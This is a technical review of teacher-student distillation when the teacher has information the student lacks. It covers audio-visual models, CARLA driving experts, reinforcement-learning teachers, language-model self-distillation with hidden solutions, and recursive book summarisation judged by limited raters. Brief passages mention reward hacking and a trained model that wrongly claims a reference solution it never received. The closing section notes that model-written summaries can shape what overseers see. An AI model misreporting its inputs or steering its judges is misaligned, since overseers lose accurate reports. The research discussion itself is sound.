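Here the correct-class part did more harm. A likely reason is that Chen and colleagues adjusted their data to make the modalities about equally accurate, and Huo did not. On AVE, the image network was right only 31.6% of the time. It gave the correct class an average probability of 0.36, while the sound network gave it 0.90. Matching the image network's probabilities made the sound student less confident in correct answers.

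### Filtering, two-way training and choosing the teacher

Disagreement about wrong answers still hurts the student in Huo's data. For a clip of a woman singing, a sound network may rank a singing child second because the voices are similar, while an image network may rank a singing man second. Huo measures how well the two rankings agree with the Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 if the networks rank all the classes in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Dropping the examples with a negative correlation raised the AVE student's score from 46.6% to 47.9%, while dropping the same number at random raised it to only 46.8%.

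Even with the filtered wrong-class version, the sound student did worse than with no teacher. The full method also trains the teacher to match the student, so that the teacher's outputs move towards what the student can detect. It adds a proxy teacher and a proxy student that pass information between the teacher and the student in stages. With these additions, the sound student gained 2.1 points on AVE from a teacher much less accurate than itself. Distillation in the other direction raised the image student from 31.6% to 34.7%.

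Another option is to use the mutual-information condition to choose the teacher before distilling. Xie and colleagues tried this on kidney cancer, with a model that received both the teacher's and the student's data. Protein measurements contained more information about the cancer subtype than gene activity did, but shared less information with the student's gene-copy data. Distillation from gene activity, which met the condition, raised F1 from 0.959 to 0.973, while distillation from protein measurements, which did not, lowered F1 from 0.972 to 0.960.

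The protein measurements missed the threshold by 0.01 nats, less than the uncertainty in such estimates. On the sentiment data, three standard estimators gave 1.35, 0.80 and 0.38 nats for the information shared by words and images. The condition held under all three, but they could easily give different answers in a case as close as the kidney data.

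## Camera-based drivers taught by an expert that reads the simulator's state

A student that drives affects what it sees next, unlike one that only recognises sounds or objects. In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained such a student in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in two stages that researchers still use.

1. A privileged agent learns to drive from the simulator's own data. Its input is a map of the surroundings seen from above, with the exact positions of lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. It learns by copying about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot.
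2. A student learns to copy the privileged agent. Its input is the image from one forward-facing camera.

Both also receive the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". They output points on the road to steer towards, and a simple controller converts these into steering, throttle and braking. After training, the student drives without the map.

The first agent can learn to act without interpreting images, so the second agent mainly has to learn to interpret them. But splitting the task this way did not help by itself. The figures below are success rates in a town and weather that the second agent had not trained on.

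| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Copying the autopilot directly | 20% |
| Two stages | 16% |
| Two stages, with labels for the student's own driving | 64% |
| Two stages, with labels for all four commands | 96% |
| Two stages, with both | 100% |

The gains came from labels that recordings of the autopilot could not provide. When the student drifts towards the kerb, the privileged agent can receive the exact state at that moment and output a path back to the lane. In this procedure, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the student drives, the privileged agent labels the situations the student reached, and the student trains again with those examples added to the data. The privileged agent can also output a path for every command at once, so a single image of a junction teaches the student to turn left, turn right and go straight.

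The 20% figure for direct copying understates how well the older approach worked, because the autopilot's recordings contained almost no mistakes to recover from. Earlier systems had deliberately added such mistakes, and one of them, CILRS, reached 92% on the same routes.

Chen and colleagues also tried having one network predict the map from the camera image and another drive from the predicted map. This approach reached at most 65% in the new town. When images were slightly unfamiliar, the first network predicted wrong maps, and the driving network failed on those maps.

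### Two correct actions that average to a crash

DAgger gives the student labels for more situations, but not the information the expert used to choose them. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the middle lane of three. A second vehicle stands just beyond it, hidden from the camera by the lorry, and is equally likely to be in the left or right lane. The expert reads both vehicles' positions from the simulator and moves 3 metres sideways into the free lane. The student gets the same image whichever lane the second vehicle is in.

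| Student's move | Average squared error | Average absolute error | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m left | 18 | 3 | Hits the second vehicle half the time |
| Straight on | 9 | 3 | Always hits the lorry |
| 3 m right | 18 | 3 | Hits the second vehicle half the time |

Under squared error, the student's best output is the average of the expert's two moves, which is to drive straight into the lorry. Under absolute error, the loss used in *Learning by Cheating*, going left, going right and driving straight are equally good. A student that outputs probabilities for "left" and "right" would learn 50% for each and crash half the time.

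A careful driver would slow down until the lorry no longer blocked the camera's view. The expert never demonstrates this because it reads what is behind the lorry from the simulator's state. Having the expert label the student's own approach to the lorry would only produce more contradictory labels.

This is an example of the imitation gap, which Weihs and colleagues illustrate with a corridor that has a goal at one end. The teacher walks straight to the goal. The student starts in the middle and can't see either end, so it learns to step left or right at random. If each end is 10 steps away and the student can see one step ahead, it takes 81 steps on average to come within sight of an end, compared with 9 for a student that picks a direction and keeps to it.

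### Restricting what the expert can use

In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) tested how much these differences matter in CARLA. They started from PDM-Lite, a hand-written expert that plans a detailed route and brakes when it predicts a collision from the exact positions and speeds of other road users. They identified three asymmetries between this expert and its students.

The first is visibility, because PDM-Lite reacts to pedestrians and vehicles that the student's camera can't see. The new expert, also called LEAD, ignores road users outside the camera's view, with allowances for their size, the weather and the time of day. It stops only for traffic lights inside the camera's view. The student doesn't receive the speed limit and often can't see a sign showing it, so the expert also drives no faster than the typical speed of nearby traffic.

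Even when the student can see a car, it may not have an exact measure of its speed. PDM-Lite does, so it can safely pass through a small gap. A student that copies the manoeuvre leaves the same small margin without the precise information that made it safe. The LEAD expert therefore brakes near visible hazards even when it predicts no collision, and it slows down at night and in heavy rain. When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the other vehicles as larger than they are.

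The third asymmetry is intent. The expert followed a dense route, but the student received only one target point at a time. If that point was in the next lane, the student often steered sharply towards it, ignoring other traffic. Here the researchers left the expert's route unchanged and gave the student the previous, current and next target points.

To measure the effect of the first two changes, they trained the same student, TFv5, on the same amount of data from each expert. TFv5 uses cameras and LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The driving score is the percentage of a route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 km, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 m.

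| Cumulative change | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite as the expert | 22.51 | 83.56 |
| Expert restricted for visibility and uncertainty | 34.05 | 84.94 |
| One layer removed from the student | 40.70 | 87.26 |
| Three target points instead of one | 42.13 | 89.29 |
| More data, more sensors and a larger image network | 62 | 95.2 |

Only the step from the first row to the second measures the effect of restricting the expert. The restriction added 11.5 points on the long routes and 1.4 on the short ones. The gain is probably larger on long routes because infraction penalties are multiplied together, and a longer route has more infractions.

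The expert's own driving score hardly changed from PDM-Lite to LEAD. Both scored 73 on Longest6 v2, and on Bench2Drive PDM-Lite scored 97.0 and LEAD scored 96.8. But LEAD completed 93% of the long routes' distance while PDM-Lite completed 100%, so LEAD must have had fewer or milder infractions to reach the same score. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, draws a general distinction between how well an expert drives and how easily a student can learn from it.

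The layer removed in the third row had fed the target point into the steering at a late stage, while the student chose its speed without using the target. Removing this layer and adding target points made the student less fixated on the target, but the student also left its route more often. Steering hard towards the target had brought it back after a mistake.

The final score of 95.2 depends on much more than the expert, since the last row also includes radar, a wider camera view, and 73 hours of driving instead of 40. This student completed only 86.8% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, compared with 96.6% for its expert. A distance-adjusted version of the score was 4.0 in a town left out of training, compared with 14.7 when the training data included that town.

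Nguyen and colleagues changed visibility and uncertainty together, so their result doesn't separate the two. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) tested a restricted field of view separately. The method lets a camera-based student drive, hands control to an expert when a collision is likely, and trains on the expert's corrections. Without the restriction, the student's Bench2Drive score was 0.6 points lower and its success rate 2.9 points lower. They trained only one model for this comparison, so the 0.6-point difference could easily be due to chance.

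Their expert scored 93.4 with a success rate of 82%, below PDM-Lite's 97.0 and 92%. They attribute the gap partly to their expert's restricted view. Using their expert instead of PDM-Lite in another training method did not improve the student. The timing of the takeovers may have mattered more, because that method often intervened before the student reached the dangerous situations where a better correction would help.

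Exact information may also be less valuable to an expert than it seems. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) compared planners that receive the true scene with systems that interpret sensor data, and found that receiving the true scene gave no large inherent advantage. This could explain why the LEAD expert lost so little. The approach mostly requires human work, since someone has to write rules for what each set of sensors can show. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are specific to driving and that they tested only a hand-written expert.

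### Penalising actions the student cannot copy

If the teacher is a network trained by reinforcement learning, its training can discourage behaviour that the student can't copy. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, change the teacher's reward to

r(s, a) − KL(teacher's actions ‖ student's actions).

The teacher loses reward whenever it enters a situation where the student would act differently. A second term directly adjusts the teacher's network to make its actions more like the student's.

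Computing the penalty would normally require a camera image for every step of the teacher's training. A third network avoids this by predicting the student's action from the teacher's input. Training then needs camera images only for the sample of situations used to update this network and the student.

In one experiment, a short route to the goal led through a maze of safe cells and lava that the student couldn't tell apart. An ordinary teacher took the safe path through the maze, and its students failed to follow it. The penalised teacher went around the maze, and its student reached the goal in every test.

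In another test, a drone had to avoid pillars. The teacher received the distance to each pillar, while the student had a camera that might be pointing elsewhere. All the teachers succeeded more than 98% of the time, but students trained with DAgger succeeded only 8% of the time. The new method reached 46%, and its teacher learned to point the camera in the direction of flight. Without the penalty and the adjustment to the teacher, the method still reached 38%, so other parts of it, including layers that the teacher and student shared, produced much of the improvement. The penalty and adjustment helped more when a robot arm had to open a drawer, raising success from 61% to 88%. One teacher learned to keep the arm from blocking the camera's view of the handle.

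The penalty comes from a known limit on how much worse than its teacher a student can do:

teacher's return − student's return ≤ 2√2 · r_max · √ε/(1 − γ)².

Here r_max is the largest possible reward per step, ε is the average KL divergence between their actions, and γ is the discount that makes later rewards count less. With γ = 0.99, the limit is larger than any possible difference in returns unless ε is below about 0.00005. The limit is therefore a reason to reduce the divergence, but it guarantees little about the resulting student.

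The method has to train the teacher and student together, so it can't use a fixed expert such as PDM-Lite. It also needs a weight for the penalty, and setting it too high may make the teacher more predictable but lower its performance.

### Giving the teacher only what both can see

*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) restricts the teacher's input instead of changing the reward. Two encoders convert the teacher's and student's observations into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training makes the two embeddings from the same moment similar to each other and different from embeddings of other moments. Information that only the teacher has doesn't help match the pairs, so the embeddings tend to omit it. The teacher learns to act from its embeddings, and the student later uses the same policy with its own.

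The reward must not influence the encoders, or they learn to include private information because it helps the teacher. In a task called Corners, where only the teacher observes which of four corners is the goal, letting the reward change the encoders reduced the student's success rate from 100% to 28%. When the reward could not change them, a separate network identified the goal from the teacher's embeddings only 25.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. It still identified the agent's position, which both teacher and student observe, perfectly.

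The researchers compared students on four simulated tasks, including TunnelVision, where the student has to turn to see obstacles beside it; CollectHealth, which takes place in a 3D room; and QuarterCheetah, where the student controls a running robot using partly masked images.

| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah (return) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a fixed set of recordings | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
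| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| Student-Informed Teacher Training | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |
| Reward only, from the student's view | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |

The penalty also lowered the teacher's own performance. In QuarterCheetah, a teacher trained with Student-Informed Teacher Training scored 963, compared with 2,187 for an ordinary teacher. An earlier method with a similar shared representation, *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), avoids changing the teacher's reward, on the grounds that this can disrupt learning or lead to reward hacking.

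In the first two tasks, a student with no teacher did as well as RAIL, so only the other two show an advantage over learning from reward alone. RAIL requires paired observations of the same moments, which a simulator can supply but separately recorded data may lack. Mammadov and colleagues do not guarantee that the shared embeddings exclude all private information, and none of their tasks involved driving.

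### Training teacher and student in step

Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, allow the teacher to use private information but repeatedly bring it back to the student's behaviour. Each round has four steps:

1. The teacher, which they call the guider, acts and collects experience.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the guider.
3. The student copies the improved guider.
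4. The guider returns to the student's current policy.

In one example, a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. It is worth 2 behind the left door and 1 behind the right. A fully informed teacher always opens the correct door, so a student that copies it without knowing where the prize is picks a door at random and earns 0.75 on average. The student would earn 1 on average by always choosing left.

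Suppose the guider and the student both start by opening the left door half the time. After a small update, the guider might open it 60% of the time when the prize is on the left and 45% when it is on the right. The first change is twice as large because the left prize is worth twice as much. The student copies the average, 52.5%, and the guider restarts from there. Over many rounds, copying alone moves the student towards always choosing left.

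Li and colleagues prove that, with exact updates and a sufficiently flexible guider, the student improves as it would under a standard form of reinforcement learning. Their practical versions only keep the guider close to the student, and also train the student on rewards. On simulated robots with noisy readings that left out joint speeds, these versions generally did better than the alternatives. Methods that first trained a fully informed teacher worked well on only two of the robots, and got worse quickly as the noise increased.

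This method can't use a fixed expert either, and it requires choosing how far ahead of the student the guider may get. In one difficult memory task, it did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning because the student's memory lost information that the guider still had.

### Learning from reward where copying fails

A student can also keep a fixed teacher and stop copying it in some situations. Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, trains an extra network to predict the teacher's action from the student's view. The student's loss is

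w · (imitation loss) + (1 − w) · (reinforcement learning loss),

where w is close to 1 if the prediction matches the teacher and close to 0 if it doesn't. In front of the lorry, the extra network would give 50% to each side while the teacher was certain of one. The student would then learn from reward and could discover that it should slow down.

Copying the teacher first can make it harder to learn from reward afterwards. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, one of four doors requires a code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, but only the teacher knows which is which. A student that copies the teacher opens one of these three at random and earns −0.67 on average. It also learns never to try the door with the code, so later training on rewards has to undo this habit before the student can find the code by trial and error.

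ADVISOR outperformed pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two on a range of navigation and coordination tasks. But the teacher contributes little where the learner cannot copy it. Li and colleagues found that ADVISOR did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on a simulated four-legged robot with incomplete readings.

The need for these remedies depends on how much the student can infer. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) measures the student's remaining uncertainty as 1 minus the probability of the most likely hidden state, given everything the student has observed. For the lorry it is 0.5, and it falls to zero once the camera can see past the lorry. In tests on simulated walking robots, copying a privileged expert was competitive with reinforcement learning when movements were nearly predictable, but less competitive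 when the researchers added noise to the motors. Training the expert with extra motor noise could also produce better students, even if the real task had less noise. A similar gap can affect language models whose teacher has read extra context.

Learning to drive from reward takes a lot of computation when every trial requires new camera images. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses reinforcement learning only to train a teacher that works from maps and positions. The teacher then labels the situations that a camera-based student reaches. In a test without images, this method matched direct reinforcement learning while using about a thousandth as many interactions with the simulator. It solves the computation problem, but the imitation gap remains because the teacher still has information that the camera doesn't capture.

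### From simulated to real roads

Moving from a simulator to a real car changes the student's view again, even if the camera is in the same position. Real streets have different textures, lighting and clutter, and people drive differently from a hand-written expert. *Learning by Cheating* left this step to future work.

Nguyen and colleagues used the CARLA simulator's labels for what was in each image, but took the driving from real recordings to avoid mixing the LEAD expert's driving style with that of human drivers. They matched the simulated cameras to the real ones and removed LiDAR and radar from the student's inputs, because not all the real datasets included those sensors.

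| Test | Without CARLA data | With CARLA data | Reference driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 94.5 (human) |
| NAVSIM v2 | 28.3 | 31.4 | 51.3 (privileged planner) |
| Waymo | 7.51 | 7.76 | 8.10 (human) |

The simulated data closed 11% of the gap to the reference driver on NAVSIM v1, 13% on NAVSIM v2 and 42% on Waymo. These gains are evidence that exact labels for simulated images help a model interpret real ones. They don't show whether the restricted expert's decisions would also transfer, because the student never copied those decisions on this data.

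All three tests are largely open-loop, meaning that the model's plan doesn't determine what it sees next. NAVSIM v1 takes a moment from a real recording and scores a four-second plan for safety, progress and comfort. NAVSIM v2 also has the model plan again from artificial views near the recorded route. The Waymo test compares five-second plans with human ratings and deliberately includes rare and dangerous events. These tests can reveal that a model misreads a real street or plans to drive off it, but they can't show whether it would recover from its own mistakes, because its plans never move the car.

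In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested driving models on turns in three simulators that reconstruct scenes from real recordings and let the model drive. Four of the models had planned successfully on 86% to 95% of NAVSIM's turns. When they drove in the simulators, they completed only 9% to 68% of the turns, depending on the model and simulator, even though the rules for passing were more lenient. The recorded human drives passed on 88% to 100% of the turns.

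Small errors inside the junction were often enough to cause failure. Turning the car 4 degrees as it entered made the three models tested fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise completed. Moving it 5 cm sideways had almost no effect. Correcting each plan by the car's heading error, typically less than 2 degrees, let the models complete about half of the turns they had failed.

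Training on the student's own mistakes helped here, as it had in CARLA. Gao and colleagues retrained a lane-keeping model that had completed 19% of the turns in one of the simulators. Retraining on recorded driving raised this to 51%, and retraining with DAgger raised it to 76%.

Da Col and colleagues started from the camera-only student developed with LEAD and tested it on other reconstructed scenes, where it scored 26.5%. Further training on human recordings lowered the score to 12.8%, whereas training on their privileged teacher's labels for the student's own driving raised it to 41.8%. But the student's at-fault collision rate also rose, from 10.2% to 23.4%. When the teacher plans a path, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, so its labels don't account for how real drivers would react.

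## Language models taught by a copy that has read the solution

A language model can learn from a better-informed teacher even when both work only with text. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD) for mathematics, in which the teacher is a copy of the student that is also given the solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes the procedure step by step.

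1. The student receives a problem and writes an answer of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher receives the problem, the reference solution and the student's answer. It writes nothing. At each position in the answer, it gives a probability to every token that could come next.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing the KL divergence between them, averaged over all positions. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

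After training, the student works from the problem alone. In a related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), the teacher receives feedback, such as the error message from running the student's program, instead of a solution.

As in DAgger, the student produces the situations and the teacher labels them. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning with a reward for a correct final answer. In GRPO, a common version, the model writes several answers to each problem, and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average. Every token in an answer then gets the same credit. OPSD instead gives each token its own target, which can save a lot of computation. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, for 50 steps with each method. Its mathematics score rose from 34.0% to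 38.0% with OPSD and to 37.1% with GRPO, but OPSD took 0.66 GPU-hours and GRPO took 114.

### The part of the target that depends on the solution

Suppose a type of problem can be solved with algebra or with a diagram, and half the reference solutions use each. The teacher assigns 90% probability to the opening of whichever solution it has read. The student can't tell which solution the teacher has read, so its best prediction is 50% for each opening. This leaves a loss of 0.53 bits on new problems.

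Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, prove that the OPSD loss splits in two, as it does in other distillation under log loss:

OPSD loss = KL(average teacher ‖ student) + I(next token; solution | problem, answer so far).

The student can reduce only the first term, its distance from the teacher's average over the possible solutions.

The average may be good, since both algebra and a diagram would work here. Yang and colleagues attribute the harm to the individual training examples, each of which pulls the student towards one solution. These pulls cancel on average, but they don't get smaller as the student approaches the average teacher. The researchers argue that the pulls eventually teach the student to associate problems with specific solutions. Their proof covers the size of the pulls but not this last step. The step is plausible, because a student can lower its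 training loss by memorizing the one solution paired with each training problem, without getting better at new problems.

Leakage did occur. One trained model wrote that the reference solution contradicted its calculation, although it had received no reference solution. Mentions of an unseen solution became more common over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The gap between teacher and student stopped shrinking after a few steps, whereas it kept shrinking when the teacher was a larger model with no hidden information.

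Putting less information in each target did not stop the leakage. It was worse than with the full probabilities when the student trained only on the teacher's most likely token at each position, and lower but still increased when the student trained only on its own most likely token.

### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

In *PAST*, Feng, Feng and Chen (2026) prove that a teacher can succeed every time without improving its student. In their Proposition 4, an answer is a string of T bits and is correct if all the bits are the same. The student chooses each bit by flipping a fair coin. Two of the 2^T strings are correct, so the student's success rate is 2/2^T = 2^(1−T).

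The teacher receives the student's complete string and outputs that string's last bit at every position. When the teacher writes its own string this way, all the bits match, so the string is always correct.

Now the teacher labels the student's strings. Suppose T = 3 and the student has written 00. Its third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the teacher's labels for that bit average to 50% for 0 and 50% for 1, which are the probabilities the student already uses. The same holds at every other position, because the last coin flip is independent of the earlier ones. Exact distillation therefore leaves the student unchanged.

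| Length T | Teacher's success | Student's success before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 6.25% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.2% |

The student has all the information it needs. It could choose the first bit at random, repeat it, and always be correct. Training on rewards would favour this strategy, since after 00 only another 0 succeeds. Training the student to copy the teacher's own strings would also favour it, since for T = 3 those strings are only 000 and 111. The method fails here because the teacher labels the student's strings using a bit that the student hasn't written yet.

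As with the imitation gap in driving, the proposition means that a teacher's success rate guarantees nothing about its student. It doesn't mean that OPSD usually fails, because the teacher in ordinary OPSD has the solution rather than the student's later tokens. Feng and colleagues also prove that distillation helps when the teacher, averaged over the hidden information, favours tokens from which the student, continuing alone, is more likely to succeed.

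### Models that reason at length

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tested OPSD on thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They trained five of these models on 15,000 math problems with full solutions and evaluated them on three competitions of 30 problems each, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Model | Before | After OPSD | Relative change |
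|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −1% |

A comparison with a different teacher suggests that the hidden solution is the cause. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose to 39.2% when Qwen3-8B taught it without seeing the solutions, but fell to 35.0% when the same teacher had them.

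With answers limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did about as well as the original models or better. At the longest limit, about 39,000 tokens, they were less accurate than the original models, and their answers were roughly 20% shorter.

A teacher that has read the solution has little need to write "wait" or "maybe". In one correct answer, the student began a self-correction with "but". The informed teacher gave this word a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student did. After training with the informed 8B teacher, Qwen3-1.7B wrote "wait" 2.5 times per thousand tokens, down from 3.9. After training with the uninformed teacher, the rate was 3.8. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) also finds that self-distillation can suppress expressions of uncertainty.

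Kaur and colleagues do not claim that losing these words caused the lower scores. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tests this more directly by fine-tuning four models on 800 of their own reasoning texts, written without expressions of uncertainty. All four got worse on a mathematics competition, and the strongest fell from 50% to 30%.

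Instruction-tuned models, which answer without such long reasoning, tend to gain slightly. Kaur and colleagues trained two on a number puzzle called Countdown, and each improved by 0.6 points. But one of the two thinking models they trained the same way gained 1.6 points, so this comparison is weak evidence that the two kinds of model differ. Li, Xue and colleagues found a clearer difference in mathematics, where two instruction-tuned models gained 1.3 and 1.5 points, while thinking models of the same sizes and families lost 4.7 and 9.6.

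Qwen3-1.7B lost the most in Kaur's experiments, but in Feng's it gained 4.2 points from OPSD on the same three competitions. Training details probably explain some of the difference. Kaur and colleagues trained on answers of up to 4,096 tokens and used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. When Li, Xue and colleagues switched Qwen3-1.7B from the KL to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a gain of 1.3 points became a drop of 2.7, though no single loss function was best for every model.

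Shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation either. In one of Li and Xue's comparisons, thinking models wrote 18% more after OPSD and still lost 2.8 points. In the worst case, OPSD reduced a 4B model's mathematics score from 34.7% to 2.0%. Li and Xue had just fine-tuned that model on worked reasoning.

### What the teacher reads

Li, Xue and colleagues also varied the extra text. The table gives the average change in score, in percentage points, over five models.

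| Teacher's extra text | Training answers up to 256 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

Kaur and colleagues found the reverse for the final answer, which kept thinking models closer to their original performance than full solutions did.

The most informative row is the unrelated solution, which contains nothing about the problem yet did as much harm as the real solution when the training answers were longer. It also made little difference whether the answers given to the teacher were correct. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 39.9% when its teacher had correct whole-number answers, and to 42.2% when the answers were wrong. Much of OPSD's effect, good or bad, may therefore come from how any extra text changes the teacher's predictions, in which case leakage of the solution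 is only part of the problem.

Feedback on the student's own answer looks more promising. Robert and Qader report in their review that SDPO with error messages scored 48.8% on a programming benchmark, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. They also describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic model rewrote only the wrong steps of the student's answer. Students whose teacher read this rewrite scored 5.3 points higher than those whose teacher read the reference solution.

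Robert and Qader propose that extra information is safe if the student could reconstruct it once deployed. Their proposal fits error messages, because the mistake is in the program the student wrote, but it doesn't explain why correct final answers did more harm than unrelated solutions.

### Learning from actions without the reasoning

Companies often hide their best models' reasoning but show the actions. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) used actions recorded from DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model, to train agents that plan trips or serve shoppers by calling software tools. The teacher received either the tool calls with their arguments, only the names of the tools, or a hint that the trained model had written from a recording.

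In π-Distill, the researchers' main method, the teacher and student are the same network, but only the teacher is given the extra text. The teacher attempts the task and earns the task's reward minus a penalty for acting differently from the student, and the student learns from the teacher's attempts. The researchers also tested a version of OPSD in which the student attempts the task and earns the reward minus a penalty for acting differently from the teacher. Unlike in the original OPSD, the student learns from the reward as well as from the teacher.

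| Training of Qwen3-8B | Trip planning | Shop service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| Copying DeepSeek's actions and reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| OPSD with a reward | 37.5% | 27.3% |
| π-Distill, teacher and student trained equally | 41.1% | 30.6% |

π-Distill did better than the method that had access to DeepSeek's reasoning, and on trip planning it came close to DeepSeek's own 45.0%. Each score is the best average over three consecutive checkpoints, however, so a later decline like the one Yang and colleagues found would not show.

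For OPSD, calls with arguments usually worked best. The exception was Qwen3-8B on shop service, where they worked worst and made the teacher's predictions differ most from the student's. When π-Distill trained only the student, tool names alone worked best on shop service, probably because they changed the teacher's behaviour least.

Penaloza and colleagues looked for leaks by measuring the KL divergence at each token. A few tokens that referred to the extra text, such as "hint", had very high values. Penalizing these tokens made little difference to final performance, and a student that stops writing "hint" can still act as if it had been given one.

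### Repairs and how they compare

In RLSD, Yang and colleagues' fix, the reward determines whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the teacher affects only by how much. If an answer is correct, each token's credit is multiplied by the ratio of the teacher's probability for it to the student's, limited to between 0.8 and 1.2. If the answer is wrong, the ratio is inverted. For example, if the student gives a token in a correct answer a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 30%, the ratio is 1.5, which the limit reduces to 1.2.

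In practice, the adjustment was even smaller. RLSD started it at half weight, so it changed a token's credit by at most 10%, and phased it out over the first 50 of 200 steps. A 2.3-point gain over GRPO is surprisingly large for such a small change, and Yang and colleagues tested only one model.

*DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) changes the target instead. It multiplies the teacher's probability, raised to the power 1 − α, by the student's, raised to the power α, and rescales the results to sum to 1. α rises as the teacher and student disagree more. If the teacher gives two options 90% and 10%, the student gives them 50% each, and α is 0.5, the target is 75% and 25%. This weakens leaks, but it also weakens the teacher's corrections of real mistakes, because the two disagree there too.

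In PAST, the teacher reads both the solution and the student's complete answer, and is itself trained. It learns to match the student on correct answers, while on wrong ones it is rewarded for reaching the right result and penalised for moving away from the student's behaviour.

| Repair | Test | Score | Scores of the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLSD | Five benchmarks with images, 8B model | 56.2% | GRPO 53.9%, SDPO 52.7%, OPSD 52.5% |
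| DemoPSD | Science questions in four fields | Up to 4.2% better | GRPO and SDPO |
| PAST | Three mathematics competitions, 1.7B model | 48.4% | H2SD 45.4%, SD-Zero 44.0%, OPSD 42.8%, GRPO 40.5% |

SD-Zero and H2SD also use the student's completed answers. The PAST comparison is the broadest of the three and has three training runs per method, but it includes neither RLSD nor DemoPSD. PAST gained only 0.8 points on a 4B model, and that result comes from a single run.

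Baseline results also vary between studies. OPSD improved on the untrained model on all five of Yang's benchmarks, but in *CEPO* (2026) both OPSD and SDPO fell below the untrained model on four of five. A repair's advantage over OPSD therefore depends partly on how well OPSD works in that setup. Li, Xue and colleagues tried a simpler repair, training only on selected tokens, and found no version that helped consistently across models.

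## Summaries and arguments given to judges who cannot see the source

Unlike the teacher in self-distillation, which has read more than the student, a judge of work on long documents has often read less than the model it rates. A person may have ten minutes to rate an answer that draws on a whole book or dozens of web pages. Researchers have therefore had models prepare summaries, quotes or arguments for the judge to read. This saves time, but it lets the model shape the judge's view with its own words. Lang and colleagues' analysis of software agents did not cover this case.

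### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, to summarise novels. Their raters needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to write a summary. Dividing the work made each task more than 50 times shorter:

1. A program cuts the book into about 200 pieces of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarises each piece.
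2. The model summarises these summaries in groups of 10 to 13.
3. It summarises the results in groups of up to eight, and repeats this until one summary covers the whole book. This usually takes four rounds in all.

Raters compared pairs of summaries, and their choices were used to train a reward model. At the lowest level, raters read the text of the book. At higher levels, they read only the summaries from the level below, and they were told to judge the new summary against those lower-level summaries, regardless of what the book said.

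Omissions therefore accumulate unnoticed. If each of four rounds keeps an important detail 80% of the time, the detail reaches the final summary only 41% of the time. Once a round drops it, every later summary that leaves it out is faithful to its input. A model that restored the detail would lose marks for accuracy, because the rater's text doesn't mention it.

Mistakes in lower-level summaries pass into higher ones in the same way. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, but this isn't clear from the passage alone, and the model summarised it as a marriage proposal. Raters at the next level would have had no reason to doubt the summary. Summaries can also leave out details that become important only later, such as a clue in a mystery, or hints of a growing resentment that are each too small for a chapter summary.

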